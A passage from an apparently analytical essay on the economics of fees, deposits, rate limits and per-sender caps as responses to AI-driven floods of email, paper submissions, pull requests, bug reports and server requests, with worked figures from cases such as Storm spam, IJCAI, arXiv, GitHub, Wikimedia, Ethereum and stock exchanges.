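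It is less clear whether the spammers would have paid the fee. Storm sent its spam from other people's computers, so a provider that bills the account would have billed the owners. On average, each computer in the pharmacy campaign was told to send about 11,000 emails, and servers accepted about a quarter of them, so a fee of 1 cent per accepted email would have added about $26 to its owner's bill. Some owners would have noticed and cleaned up their computers, which would have reduced the spam, but the fee would have reached the spammers only indirectly.

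### How AI changes the break-even price

AI can raise the response rate by tailoring each email to its reader. In a 2024 experiment, Fred Heiding and colleagues sent phishing emails to 101 people. Of those who received a generic email, 12% clicked the link. The rate was 54% for emails that an AI system had researched and written without human help, the same as for emails written by human experts.

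If the pharmacy's sales had risen by the same factor of 4.5, each email would have earned 0.0035 cents. Writing a separate email for each recipient costs about 0.3 cents in tokens, about 85 times as much, so tailoring would have lost money. Tailoring is profitable in frauds that take a lot from each victim.

| Sender | Chance that a message succeeds | Takings per success | Break-even price before costs |
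|---|---|---|---|
| Storm's pharmacy spam, as measured | 1 in 12.4 million | $98 | 0.0008 cents |
| The same spam with 4.5 times the response | 1 in 2.8 million | $98 | 0.0035 cents |
| A shop writing to likely customers (assumed) | 1 in 500 | $30 | 6 cents |
| A tailored fraud (assumed) | 1 in 20,000 | $2,000 | 10 cents |

A fee drives out the senders who earn the least per message, whatever harm they do. In 2008 those senders were spammers, so a tiny fee would have worked well. In the table, a fee high enough to stop the tailored fraud also stops the shop. A 1-cent fee would still be worthwhile because it would remove most bulk spam, but it would leave the frauds that do the most harm per message.

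### Paying with computing time

A fee in money requires every sender to have a way to pay. In 1992, the computer scientists Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed that senders spend computing time instead. The sender's computer would solve a puzzle made from the message, the recipient's address and the time, so a solution could not be reused for another recipient. Solving the puzzle might take ten seconds, but the receiving computer could check the answer almost instantly. At ten seconds per email, one computer could send at most 8,640 a day, and someone who sends twenty would not notice the delay.

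Ben Laurie and Richard Clayton argued in 2004 that making computers solve a puzzle for each email they send cannot work as a defense against spam. They estimated how hard the puzzle would have to be to make spam unprofitable, and how hard it would have to be if spammers solved it on hijacked computers, and got similar answers. They found from the records of a large internet provider that a puzzle that hard would prevent many honest customers from sending their usual mail.

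In Storm's 26-day campaign, a computer with 11,000 emails to send would have needed only about 31 hours to solve the ten-second puzzles. To slow the campaign, the puzzle would have had to take more than three minutes per email. A charity writing to its 10,000 subscribers from one computer would then need over three weeks. Recipients could exempt senders they know, which would help the charity but not a shop that writes to new customers.

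Operators of AI agents usually rent their computers, so they would pay for the time. If a processor costs 4 cents an hour, ten seconds cost about 0.01 cents. That is more than Storm earned from an email and far less than the tailored fraud earns, so the puzzle has the same weakness as a small fee in money. (Some websites now set similar puzzles for crawlers.)

### A deposit that the recipient can keep

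Thede Loder, Marshall Van Alstyne and Rick Wash proposed a charge that depends on what the recipient thinks of the message. A stranger who writes to someone puts down a deposit, and the recipient reads the message and either returns the money or keeps it. People can exempt senders they know.

A deposit that recipients can keep can stop harmful messages and let harmless ones through, even where a flat fee does the opposite. In the earlier example, a 6-cent fee stops the clinic's harmless reminders, worth 3 cents each, but not the fraudster's messages, worth 8 cents each. Suppose a 12-cent deposit replaces the fee, and 2% of patients keep the clinic's deposits while 80% of people keep the fraudster's. A reminder then costs the clinic about a quarter of a cent on average and a fraudulent message costs the fraudster 9.6 cents, so the reminders continue and the fraud stops.

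Loder, Van Alstyne and Wash argued that in some cases a deposit leaves recipients better off than a perfect spam filter would. A filter can use only the text of a message, but senders know more than the text shows, and a deposit gives those who expect to annoy people a reason not to write. It also pays recipients for the time they spend on bad messages.

The deposit scheme relies on recipients recognising harmful messages. If fewer than two-thirds of them keep the fraudster's deposit, the fraud becomes profitable again, and AI makes fraud harder to recognise. Mail providers could hold deposits for a month before returning them, to give victims time to discover the fraud. A recipient might also keep every deposit, which would turn the deposit back into a flat fee, though honest strangers would then stop writing to that person. Someone could create thousands of addresses to collect deposits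 from careless agents. All mail providers would also need a shared way to move small sums, which email has never had.

A deposit also limits how fast an agent with little money can write. The agent that wrote to Schneier had $4.75 in its wallet, which would have covered deposits on at most 39 outstanding messages to strangers at once.

### A cap and then a price in India

India's telecoms regulator tried first a cap and then a minimum price on text messages. In September 2011 it limited each SIM card to 100 messages a day, and it soon raised the limit to 200. In July 2012 the Delhi High Court struck down the limit on personal messages as a violation of free speech. That November the regulator required phone companies to charge at least 50 paise, about one US cent, for each message after the first 100 in a day.

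The price was easier on people with an unusual need to send many messages. Someone organising a wedding could send 300 messages in a day by paying 100 rupees for the 200 messages after the first 100, whereas the cap would have blocked the last 100.

Both rules counted messages by SIM card. A spammer sending 10,000 messages a day from one card would have owed 4,950 rupees under the minimum price, but a spammer with 100 cards could have sent just as many without paying it. Using a card's full allowance every day for a month avoids 1,500 rupees in charges, so the minimum price deters a spammer only if another card costs more than that, including the effort of getting past identity checks. A charge on every message, with no allowance, would remove this reason to spread messages across cards, but ordinary users would have to pay it too.

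India applied the cap and the minimum price alongside a do-not-disturb register and penalties for unregistered telemarketers, so even a clear fall in complaints would not show whether the cap or the price caused it. The regulator dropped the minimum price in 2020, after introducing newer controls on commercial senders.

### A fee for extra research papers

AI has made it much easier to write something that looks like a research paper, but not to judge one properly. Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei (2026), in *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit*, report that NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026. They assume two hours for a proper review and three reviews per paper, so each submission takes six hours of other researchers' time.

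IJCAI, another large AI conference, tried a fee for its 2026 meeting, held jointly with the European conference ECAI. According to IJCAI-ECAI's *Primary Paper Initiative* (2025), each submission costs $100 unless it is a "primary paper", meaning that none of its authors appears on any other submission. The money supports reviewers. A researcher with one paper therefore pays nothing, but adding a second removes the exemption from both and brings the bill to $200. Each further paper adds $100. If IJCAI's reviews take as long as Arbuzov and colleagues assume, $100 is about $17 per hour of reviewing, which is probably less than the harm.

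Even so, a flat fee suits submissions better than messages, because an author gains only if reviewers accept the paper, while a fraudster needs only to deceive a victim. In a simulation that Arbuzov and colleagues fitted to two experiments at NeurIPS, reviewers accept 5% of papers from the bottom half and 74% of those ranked between the top 3% and the top 10%. If an accepted paper is worth $2,000 to its authors, submitting the weak one is worth $100 on average and submitting the strong one $1,480. A $100 fee therefore cancels the gain from the weak paper but only 7% of the gain from the strong one.

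The results were encouraging but hard to interpret. Leiphone's *IJCAI 2026 复盘局*, a Chinese trade-press report on the closing session, says that primary papers rose to 40% of submissions from 25% in earlier years. No corresponding author had more than four papers accepted, whereas in earlier years it was not unusual for a leading researcher to have eight or more. Some of this may reflect shorter author lists, because a group can avoid the fee by leaving a shared co-author off one of its papers. IJCAI-ECAI's *Call For Papers And Projects (AI And Social Good)* also limited each author to eight submissions, so the fee was not the only new pressure on prolific authors.

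The fee does not seem to have reduced the total. Leiphone gives no total, but it reports that 541 papers from China were accepted, a rate of 13.3%, which implies about 4,070 submissions from China. It also says that China sent more than 60% of all papers. If the share was between 60% and 65%, the total was between 6,300 and 6,800. The listing site MyHuiban shows 5,404 submissions for 2025 and 5,651 for 2024, though it may count different tracks. Submissions therefore probably grew by 15 to 25% from 2025, while those to NeurIPS grew by 42%. The slower growth could be an effect of the fee, or of a decision by China's main computing society to move IJCAI from its top category of conferences to the second.

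### Limits per author

Other venues limited the number of papers instead. On 1 October 2026 the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers without waiting for a journal, began limiting each submitter to two papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) called this a stopgap and reported that September's submissions generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and volunteer moderators. The machine learning conference ICLR set a limit of 20 papers per author for 2027, and STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, set a limit of five.

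| Venue | Limit per person | Submissions before | Submissions after |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 2 a month | 40,363 (September 2026) | 42,152 (October 2026) |
| ICLR | 20, with a stricter rule for new authors | 19,525 (2026) | More than 60,000 expected (2027) |
| STOC | 5 | About 800 (each of the two previous editions) | 1,665 (2027) |

The totals rose in all three cases. The October figure for arXiv comes from Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). The forecast for ICLR comes from Arbuzov and colleagues, and the earlier ICLR count, which includes only valid submissions, comes from ICLR's retrospective (2026).

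Neither these venues nor IJCAI has a control group, so nobody knows what the totals would have been without the rules. arXiv submissions have nearly doubled in two years, growing by a little under 3% a month. At that rate, and allowing for October's extra day, arXiv would have received roughly 42,900 papers that month without a limit. The actual figure was 1.7% lower, too small a difference to mean much after one month. Submissions per day rose by about 1% from September.

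A limit that few people reach cannot reduce the total number of submissions by much. ICLR says that fewer than 0.2% of authors submitted more than 20 papers in the year before its new rules. The organisers do not consider 20 a reasonable number, but they were reluctant to set a tighter limit at short notice because junior researchers often cannot control how many papers their supervisors put their names on.

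Arbuzov and colleagues simulated a much stricter rule, under which each lead author submits only the two papers they rate highest. It saves 24% of reviewing time but excludes about 6% of the papers in the top 3%, because some prolific authors have more than two good ones. The simulation assumes that authors can judge their own papers better than a reviewer can. If they can't, the rule would exclude more good papers.

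### Rules that fall on newcomers

ICLR's stricter rule applies to papers with no author qualified to review for the conference. An author who has never published at a major venue may submit only one such paper. These papers made up about 20% of submissions the previous year. ICLR's organisers rejected a quarter of them without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of papers with an author on the reviewing committee. The organisers also say many were excellent.

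The missing reviewer is therefore only a weak sign of harm. In the simulation by Arbuzov and colleagues, authors who entered in the latest cycle make up 29% of all authors but lead 76% of the papers that ICLR's rule blocks, even though the model gives newcomers the same range of ability as everyone else. The rule blocks 3.6% of submissions and saves about 4% of reviewing hours. Past acceptance is a poor way to tell good authors from bad ones, because reviewing is noisy. When NeurIPS had two committees judge the same papers, in 2014 and again in 2021, one committee rejected about half of the papers the other accepted.

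Arbuzov and colleagues propose that every submission supply a reviewer. One of its authors would owe the conference about 3.4 hours of work, mostly ranking short summaries and reviewing the finalists. This is a charge in labour that grows with the number of submissions. Because it applies to each paper, adding authors or spreading papers over several names does not reduce the total hours owed. The proposal depends on newcomers reviewing as well as current reviewers do, which nobody has measured, and on people doing the work themselves. ICLR's organisers already complain that some reviewers hand their work to AI.

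### New names and borrowed names

Whether a limit reaches the sender depends on who counts as the sender. arXiv's limit applies to the person who uploads the paper, so the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to take turns. Five colleagues who write everything together could post ten papers a month this way. At ICLR, a new author can escape the one-paper rule by adding a qualified reviewer to the author list, and the organisers admit that this gives reviewers a reason to sell or trade "gift authorships". The 20-paper limit is partly meant to stop one reviewer from lending their name to hundreds of papers.

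Shah (2026), in *How Many Submissions May an Author Make?*, works out how to set a submission quota that people cannot get around by adding co-authors. Most venues count a paper in full against every author, which gives nobody a reason to add names but is hard on large teams. If a senior researcher has reached the limit, junior colleagues cannot submit the papers they wrote together. Dividing each paper equally among its authors solves this problem but rewards adding names. Someone with a quota of two papers could add nine fake co-authors to each paper, use up only a tenth of a paper each time, and submit twenty.

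Shah bases the charge on the credit each author receives. In a model that fits surveys of researchers, the lead author of a paper with a authors receives a share of 1/Hₐ, where Hₐ = 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/a. With ten authors, that is about 0.34. If the charge for a paper is divided equally among its authors, a lead author who adds nine fake names can submit twenty papers under a quota of two and earn 6.8 papers' worth of credit instead of two. Shah therefore charges each author at least 1/Hₐ of a paper. The same quota then allows about 5.9 ten-author papers, which earn the lead author two papers' worth of credit, so adding the fake names brings no gain.

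The rule removes the incentive to submit in bulk for people who want credit. An operator who wants to post advertisements or lies does not care about credit and can register fake authors, each with its own quota. Shah's rule, like India's, needs identities that are hard to obtain. A conference can require a publication record, though this disadvantages newcomers, but there is little that a mail provider or a website that lets anyone open an account can require.

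AI also lets people who could not have written a paper or a program before submit one, so the total number of submissions can rise even if nobody evades the limit on each sender. A limit on the total would stop the increase, but it would turn away good submissions along with bad ones unless the venue could tell them apart with little effort.

### Limits on code submissions

The same problem affects open-source software, where volunteers review changes, called pull requests, that strangers propose. *AI slop is piling up highest on the biggest open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) describes a Linux Foundation survey of 234 contributors and maintainers. Maintainers estimated that about a quarter of pull requests are low quality or AI-generated, and close to a third on projects with more than 50 contributors. The question grouped low-quality and AI-generated pull requests together, and plenty of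 AI-generated code is good, so the share that wastes people's time is probably lower.

GitHub now lets a project limit how many pull requests an outsider may have open at once. According to GitHub, anyone who reaches the limit has to close a request or wait for the project to accept one before opening another. Unlike a monthly quota, this limit adjusts to the reviewers' pace. If the limit is two and the maintainers take a week over each request, a contributor can get about two reviewed a week, and has to wait if the maintainers fall behind. A contributor can still withdraw a request and open a new one, and the queue can grow with the number of accounts.

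GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise* quotes three satisfied maintainers but gives no figures on how the limits affected the volume or quality of pull requests. It acknowledges that a limit in each project does not stop someone from submitting to hundreds of projects at once. Pull requests from an AI agent count towards its user's limit, so a user cannot get around the limit by running more agents under the same account.

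The limits are designed to apply to outsiders, including newcomers, although maintainers can exempt people they trust. Most maintainers in the Linux Foundation survey think AI makes it easier for newcomers to get involved, so a low limit may hold back people the project wants. Because projects switch the limits on at different times, GitHub could measure this effect by comparing how many first-time contributors return to projects with limits and to similar projects without them.

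### Taking away the reward

Some projects had been paying bug bounties, which are rewards for reporting security flaws. A bounty can make a bad report profitable to send. Suppose the bounty is $1,000 and an AI-made report that its sender has not checked has a 1% chance of being right. The report costs a few cents to make and earns its sender $10 on average, but an engineer may need an hour to refute it. Ending the bounty removes the financial reason to send such reports.

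The software project curl, whose code moves data over the internet in billions of devices, stopped paying bounties for reports of flaws at the end of January 2026. Its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, had described the project as overwhelmed by worthless AI-made reports in 2025. By April 2026, Zorz recounts, he said that the worthless reports had stopped and that the project was getting a growing number of good ones, nearly all made with AI's help. The bounty may therefore have attracted the worthless reports. But AI also became much better at finding real flaws in the same months, which would have improved the reports even if curl had kept paying.

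Google went further in October 2026, when its reward programme for open-source software stopped accepting most new reports because the "vast majority" were worthless, according to TechSpot's *Google pauses bug bounties for open source* (2026). The programme still accepts reports of particularly dangerous flaws and of attacks on the software supply chain, which can reach a great many users. Google plans an update in early 2027. Researchers can submit their findings to its other programmes, so some of the bad reports may move there.

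Ending a bounty costs a careful researcher far more than a careless one. Someone whose reports are right half the time loses $500 per report, while someone who sends unchecked reports loses $10. A refundable deposit costs the careless sender more. Suppose each report requires a $20 deposit, which the project returns if the flaw is real. An unchecked report then costs its sender $19.80 on average, more than the $10 it earns, while the careful researcher loses $10 on average and still expects to gain $490. The project can judge each report before it returns the money, but someone reading a convincing email would find that judgment harder. A student without $20 to spare would still need an exemption, perhaps for a first report, and the project would then again have to distinguish new people from earlier senders using new accounts.

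## Compute and network congestion: how steeply the harm rises near capacity

The harm from extra load is easier to estimate for a server than for a volunteer who reviews twenty code submissions a day. A server can handle only so many requests a second, and queueing theory gives the delay that one more request causes for everyone else.

### The delay from one more request

Suppose a server can handle an average of μ requests a second (its capacity) and λ requests a second arrive (its load). In the simplest model of a queue, requests arrive at random, vary randomly in length and wait their turn. Each takes 1/(μ − λ) seconds on average, including the wait. Raising the load by one request a second adds about 1/(μ − λ)² seconds to that average for each of the λ requests that arrive every second. One more request therefore delays the others by λ/(μ − λ)² seconds in total.

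| Load, with a capacity of 100 requests a second | Average time per request | Total delay that one more request causes others |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 seconds | 0.02 seconds |
| 80 | 0.05 seconds | 0.2 seconds |
| 90 | 0.1 seconds | 0.9 seconds |
| 95 | 0.2 seconds | 3.8 seconds |
| 99 | 1 second | 99 seconds |

If a fee is set to hold the load at 50 and demand is 10% higher than expected, the delay that one more request causes rises from 0.02 to 0.027 seconds. At a load of 90, the same error raises it from 0.9 to 99 seconds.

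Under Weitzman's test, a tax is better than a cap where the gain from another request falls more steeply than the harm rises. The slope of the harm here is (μ + λ)/(μ − λ)³, where μ is capacity and λ is load, both in requests per second. Suppose capacity is 100 and a second of someone's waiting is worth 1 cent, or $36 an hour. Each added request per second then raises the harm from the next request by 0.0012 cents at a load of 50, 0.19 cents at 90 and $1.99 at 99. If the gain from the next request falls by 0.01 cents for each request per second added, the two slopes are equal at a load of about 74, so a tax is better below that load and a cap above it.

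The switching point does not move much when the regulator gets the values wrong. If a second of waiting is really worth 2 cents, the switching point falls from 74 to 68. If the gain falls ten times as steeply, it rises to 88, and if the gain falls a tenth as steeply, it drops to 47. A regulator can therefore know roughly when to stop relying on a fixed fee without knowing exactly what people's time is worth. The test understates the case for a cap when surprises are large, because the harm curve bends upward.

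Real servers differ from the model in two ways. Large sites spread requests over many machines, which keeps delays short until the load is closer to capacity and then makes them rise more abruptly. Agents also tend to send requests in bursts, which create queues at lower average loads.

A fee can still work near capacity if it changes faster than the load does. Suppose a system can handle 100 requests per second, the load jumps from 90 to 110, and the fee changes once a day. After an hour, 36,000 requests are waiting, and a new request has to wait about six minutes. If the fee changed every second and operators responded at once, only a few dozen requests would be waiting.

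### Steady bot traffic and sudden peaks

Bots do the most harm to Wikimedia's sites when many people also want to use them. The Wikimedia Foundation explained in a post reprinted by The Signpost (2025), Wikipedia's community newspaper, that its systems can absorb sudden crowds of human readers during big news events, but that constant bot traffic leaves less room for them. In the queue, suppose the normal load is 50 and a news event adds 30. If bots add a steady 15, the delay caused by one more request rises from 0.02 to 0.05 seconds at normal times, but from 0.2 to 3.8 seconds at the peak.

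News events also make each request take more computing work. According to slides from the Wikimedia Foundation, editors keep updating an article while the crowd reads it, so the stored copies go out of date and the central servers have to assemble the page again.

In May 2026, an overload disrupted the Wikidata Query Service, which answers questions from Wikimedia's free database of facts. The disruption lasted almost four days, according to Novaknown's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Ran up a Bill* (2026), a news blog's account of Wikimedia's investigation. At its worst, half of all outside requests timed out, and six servers gave answers from data more than 20 hours old. In October, the Wikimedia Foundation reported that agents run by OpenAI had sent its servers millions of requests and may have contributed to the outage. In its technical review, the foundation blamed "aggressive web scrapers" without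 naming OpenAI, so outsiders can't tell how much of the damage AI agents caused.

GitHub is a clearer case of growth driven by agents. In its availability report for May, GitHub (2026) attributes its rapid traffic growth largely to AI-assisted and agentic software development. According to EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests* (2026), agents wrote the first draft of 110 million pull requests in September, more than 40% of the total, up from 17% in March. Monthly commits (saved changes to code) rose from 1.4 billion in April to 2.9 billion in August. In October, Tom's Hardware's *GitHub says massive influx of AI-generated code* put them at 7.4 billion, six times as many as a year before. The jump in two months is so large that the two figures may count different things.

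GitHub's August failures show how little it takes to overload a busy system. On August 6, a routine update briefly took some machines out of service when the others were already running close to their limits, and the overload spread (GitHub 2026). The incident lasted nearly eleven hours. In the queue, losing 5% of capacity at a load of 50 hardly changes the delay that one more request adds. At a load of 90, it quadruples that delay, from 0.9 to 3.6 seconds.

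On August 17 a new traffic peak overwhelmed a component in one data centre, and parts of GitHub were down for most of the working day. GitHub's *The August 17 outage, and the work ahead* (2026) attributes the outage to the company's own failure to add capacity in time, and says the growth in traffic "does not excuse these outages". The errors caused some programs to repeat their requests, and the newsletter Main Branch reports that requests to one service rose from between 7,000 and 9,000 a second to between 70,000 and 100,000. GitHub restored most services by blocking the repeated requests. A higher price would have done little during the outage, because the programs were repeating requests automatically without their users' knowledge.

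GitHub has also added capacity, which lowers the delay at any given load. It installed 4 million more processor cores in the year to October, but *GitHub availability report* (Oleksy, 2026) still lists eight incidents that month, compared with nine in May. GitHub can recover some of the cost from paying customers, whereas Wikimedia depends mostly on donations.

### Rate limits

A rate limit is a cap on how many requests a user may send in a given time. It is the most common response to crowding because a server does far less work to refuse a request than to answer it.

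In March 2026, Wikimedia announced per-user limits on all its APIs, the interfaces through which programs fetch its data. The announcement, reproduced in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Add support for new global API limits* (2026), says automated requests have risen significantly since 2024 and are putting an unsustainable load on the servers. MediaWiki's *Wikimedia APIs/Rate limits* (2026) says one aim is to reduce automated requests made without logging in, which were about a third of API requests at the end of 2025.

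Like any per-account limit, Wikimedia's lets the total grow with the number of users, and one operator can pose as several. Crossref, a non-profit that keeps records of scholarly publications, changed its limits in July 2026 because a small number of users were sending many complex requests from several internet addresses (Crossref, *Refining REST API limits for improved stability and reliability*, 2026). The limits now depend on the type of request, so looking up one record no longer counts the same as a complicated search. This brings the limits closer to the work each request causes.

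Engineers also have to find the traffic they want to limit. In the May outage, Wikimedia's engineers based their first limits on a sample of one in 128 requests, which missed a scraper. They found it four days later by reading the logs by hand. In June, GitHub (2026) ended one incident by blocking an unusual traffic pattern, but only after its staff had recognised it.

The limit also has to be low enough. On August 26, GitHub slowed incoming work to protect an overloaded database, but its engineers, who had to set the limit by hand, first set it slightly too high, so recovery took longer. GitHub plans to add an automatic limit that takes effect when the database shows signs of stress. Such a limit makes sense for agents generally, because a server with plenty of spare capacity gains almost nothing by turning requests away.

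### Puzzles and charges per page

Some websites make a visitor's browser solve a puzzle before it can load a page. The best-known tool for this is Anubis, which the programmer Xe Iaso wrote in January 2025 after Amazon's crawler overloaded Iaso's server. The browser runs a hash function on different numbers until the output starts with four zeros, which takes about 65,000 attempts on average. It then receives a pass that lasts a week.

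When the software project GNOME installed the Anubis puzzle in front of its code site, only 3% of 81,000 requests in two and a half hours got through. Most of the blocked crawlers had probably not run the puzzle's code, because they fetched pages without a full browser. The cost of solving the puzzle cannot explain the result. The security researcher Tavis Ormandy calculated in August 2025 that a cheap rented computer could solve the puzzles for all of the roughly 11,500 sites using Anubis in six minutes, which at 4 cents an hour comes to about 0.00003 cents per puzzle. An AI agent that operates an ordinary browser would pass as a person does, and could then request pages for a week without solving another puzzle.

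Cloudflare's pay per crawl system lets a website owner choose, for each crawler, whether to allow free access, charge per page or block it. A crawler that has to pay receives a reply stating the price and can repeat its request with an agreement to pay. Cloudflare collects the money and passes it to the owner. Crawlers identify themselves with a cryptographic signature, so one that pretends to be a human reader pays nothing unless Cloudflare detects it. Cloudflare said in August 2025 that websites were sending more than a billion "payment required" replies a day through its network, but this figure doesn't show how many crawlers paid.

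When Cloudflare launched the scheme in July 2025, each site set one price for all its pages. A single price suits publishers who want to be paid for their writing, but it is a poor way to charge for congestion. If a second of waiting is worth 1 cent, a price of 0.1 cents per page matches the harm from queueing only at a load of about 73. At a load of 50 the price is five times too high, and at 95 it is 38 times too low.

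Wikimedia sells access too, through a separate service for large commercial users. Wikimedia Deutschland's *The Challenge of Generative AI* (2026) presents the service as a response to the constant load from bots. The free tier allows 5,000 requests a month for individual articles and a new copy of the whole collection twice a month, according to Wikimedia Enterprise's *Enhanced free API*. Downloading the whole collection as a few large files puts far less load on the servers than requesting millions of pages. But as long as fetching pages one by one is free, a careless crawler's operator has little reason to switch.

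### How AI companies ration their own computers

AI companies face the same problem with the computers that run their models, and they can bill their users. From February to September 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek cut its prices between 16:30 and 00:30 UTC, nighttime in China, by 50% for one model and 75% for another. OpenAI and Anthropic charge half price for work that can wait up to 24 hours. Agents can use these discounts more easily than people can, because a program that summarises 10,000 documents can run at three in the morning. The companies have not published how much work the discounts moved to quieter times.

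Subscribers on a fixed monthly fee pay nothing extra for each additional request, so companies limit their usage instead. In August 2025 Anthropic added weekly limits to its subscriptions, which it expected to affect fewer than 5% of subscribers. It said some people were running its coding agent around the clock, and one had used tens of thousands of dollars' worth of computing on a $200 plan.

### A price that changes every twelve seconds

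The blockchain network Ethereum has the best-documented example of a price that rises and falls with load. Thousands of computers keep identical records of its transactions, so the network can process only a limited amount of work. It measures work in units called gas and handles transactions in blocks, about one every twelve seconds.

Since August 2021, each block has had a target and a hard maximum of twice the target. At first these were 15 million and 30 million units of gas. Every transaction must pay a base fee for each unit, and the network sets the fee for the next block by a formula:

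next fee = current fee × (1 + (gas used − target)/(8 × target)).

The base fee stays the same if a block uses exactly the target, rises by an eighth if the block is full, and falls by an eighth if it is empty. A fee of 10 becomes 11.25 after one full block, doubles after six (a little over a minute), and rises tenfold after twenty (four minutes). Users state the most they will pay, and their transactions wait if the fee is higher. The network destroys the base fee, so the operators who assemble blocks cannot earn more by filling them with fake transactions. Users can add a tip to be served sooner.

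The formula doesn't require an estimate of what transactions are worth. The target acts as a cap on average use, and the maximum protects the network during the minutes it takes the fee to adjust.

Yulin Liu and colleagues compared transactions before and after the change and found that waiting times fell and users in the same block paid more similar fees, while the general level of fees hardly changed. Daniël Reijsbergen and colleagues studied the first month and found that average use was close to the target but individual blocks swung widely between full and nearly empty. The fee also adjusted slowly when demand surged. When a company sold plots of virtual land in the spring of 2022, buyers spent more than $100 million on fees in a few hours, some of it on transactions that failed.

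The example shows that software can respond to a price that changes every few seconds. Similar swings could occur if many copies of one agent watch the same price. A website that adjusted its fee every second by the same rule would double it in six seconds at twice the target load. But Ethereum refuses any transaction that does not pay, whether from a person or a program. A website that charged everyone would lose human readers, and one that charged only agents would have to identify them.

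### Fees on trading robots

Stock exchanges began charging for automated traffic before websites did. Trading programs send huge numbers of orders and cancel most of them, and each message uses computing capacity at the exchange and at the regulator that monitors it.

In April 2012 Canada's market regulator began dividing part of its monitoring costs among brokers according to how many messages they sent, counting orders, trades and cancellations. Each message cost a small fraction of a cent. Katya Malinova, Andreas Park and Ryan Riordan found that message traffic fell by 30%. But the gap between the best prices offered to buyers and to sellers widened by 9%, which made trading more expensive for ordinary investors. Many of the heaviest senders were market makers, firms that constantly offer to buy and sell and update their offers when prices move. When updates cost more, these firms protected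 themselves by offering worse prices.

The Oslo Stock Exchange introduced a narrower fee that September. Each month, a member firm could send, without charge, 70 orders for every trade it completed. It paid 0.05 kroner, less than a US cent, for each order beyond that. The exchange did not count orders that stayed in place for at least a second, or changes that improved an offer. A firm with 1,000 trades and 100,000 counted orders would have paid for 30,000 orders, or 1,500 kroner (about $260). Kjell Jørgensen, Johannes Skjeltorp and Bernt Arne Ødegaard found that firms sent fewer orders per trade, while spreads, the volume on offer and price swings hardly changed. They attribute the difference from Canada to the design of the fee, which exempted useful offers.

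| | Ethereum | Canada | Oslo |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the fee is charged on | Computing work | Every message | Orders beyond 70 per trade, with exemptions |
| How the rate changes | With each block | With the regulator's costs and total traffic | Fixed |
| Effect on traffic | Average close to the target, with wide swings | Down 30% | Fewer orders per trade |
| Effect on other users | Shorter waits, similar fees | Spreads 9% wider | Little change |

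The Canadian result also suggests that the gain line was nearly flat, because traffic fell by almost a third in response to a tiny charge. If the line is as flat for requests from AI agents, a server near capacity should combine the fee with a hard limit.

The comparison with AI agents is weakest on identity, because every order on an exchange comes through a member firm that the exchange knows and can bill, while many crawlers hide who runs them. The Oslo rule also needs a sign of useful activity, which on an exchange is a completed trade. A shop's website could similarly allow an agent a certain number of page requests per purchase. Wikipedia has no similar measure for an agent that reads an article and answers its user's question elsewhere.

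### The cost to useful bots

Limits on crawlers have already affected programs that Wikimedia volunteers rely on. In March, a volunteer wrote on Wikitech-l (2026), a mailing list for the project's developers, that every tool he had recommended in a 2024 talk on describing images was now rate-limited in some way. Users of OpenRefine, a free program for cleaning up data, got errors when matching names to Wikidata entries. In the forum thread *Wikidata reconciliation service changes / Wikimedia rate limits*, a developer offered a change that would make the matching service identify itself properly, which should entitle it to more requests, but thought the errors would probably continue.

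When a server gives higher limits to programs that identify themselves, honest operators can qualify easily, but operators that want to hide must identify themselves to benefit. Identification also gives the server's staff someone to contact before they block anything. Crossref's *Announcing changes to REST API rate limits* says that most of its users send requests at a low rate, and a limit aimed at the heaviest users can avoid affecting them.

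In an emergency, engineers may not have time to be selective. When scrapers took down the Wikidata Query Service in January 2026, an engineer's block also stopped a user whose program made two requests an hour, Novaknown reports. The engineer later loosened the block. In the queue, at a load of 99, a request from that user delays others as much as a request from the scraper does, so if the charge matched the harm, each would pay 99 cents per request. If the scraper accounts for 40 of the 99 requests a second, blocking it alone brings the load down to 59, and the small user's next request then delays everyone else by about 0.04 seconds in total.

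## Misinformation: whether the harm of a message can be measured well enough to price

A server's load and capacity give a fair estimate of the delay that one more request causes. Nobody has a similar formula for the harm of a misleading post. That harm depends on how many people read the post, which a platform can count, and on whether the post is false, whether readers believe it, and what they are about to do, which the platform has to guess.

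### Why the number of posts is a poor guide

Suppose agents publish 1,000 posts about a town. Nobody reads 990 of them, and nine more are read but do no harm. The last is a false report that the tap water is unsafe, which reaches 50,000 people and costs them $20,000 in bottled water and missed work. The average harm is $20 per post, and a fee of that size would stop nearly all the harmless posts. It would not stop the false report if its author sells bottled water. The same problem arose with the clinic and the fraudster, but here all the harm comes from one post in a thousand.

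A charge of 40 cents per reader would match the harm done by the false report, but it would also apply to the water company's correction. If the correction reached 50,000 people, the company would pay $20,000 for undoing the harm. Unlike factory smoke, a true warning helps people who did not pay for it, so the right charge for it is negative. A regulator who cannot tell whether a post is true therefore does not know whether to tax or subsidise it.

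The harm of a false message depends as much on its timing as on its reach. A false claim that a polling station has moved can stop people from voting if it spreads on the morning of an election, but not if it spreads the day after. Tech Policy Press recounts that shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, up to 20,000 voters received automated calls that used an AI imitation of President Biden's voice to discourage them from voting. Investigators could count the calls, but not the voters who stayed home because of them.

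### How far AI can change people's minds

Researchers have good measurements of how much a conversation with AI changes the opinions people report, which is one link in this chain. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. Models told to argue with facts and evidence moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Reading a 200-word AI-written message moved people by about 7 points. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than one point.

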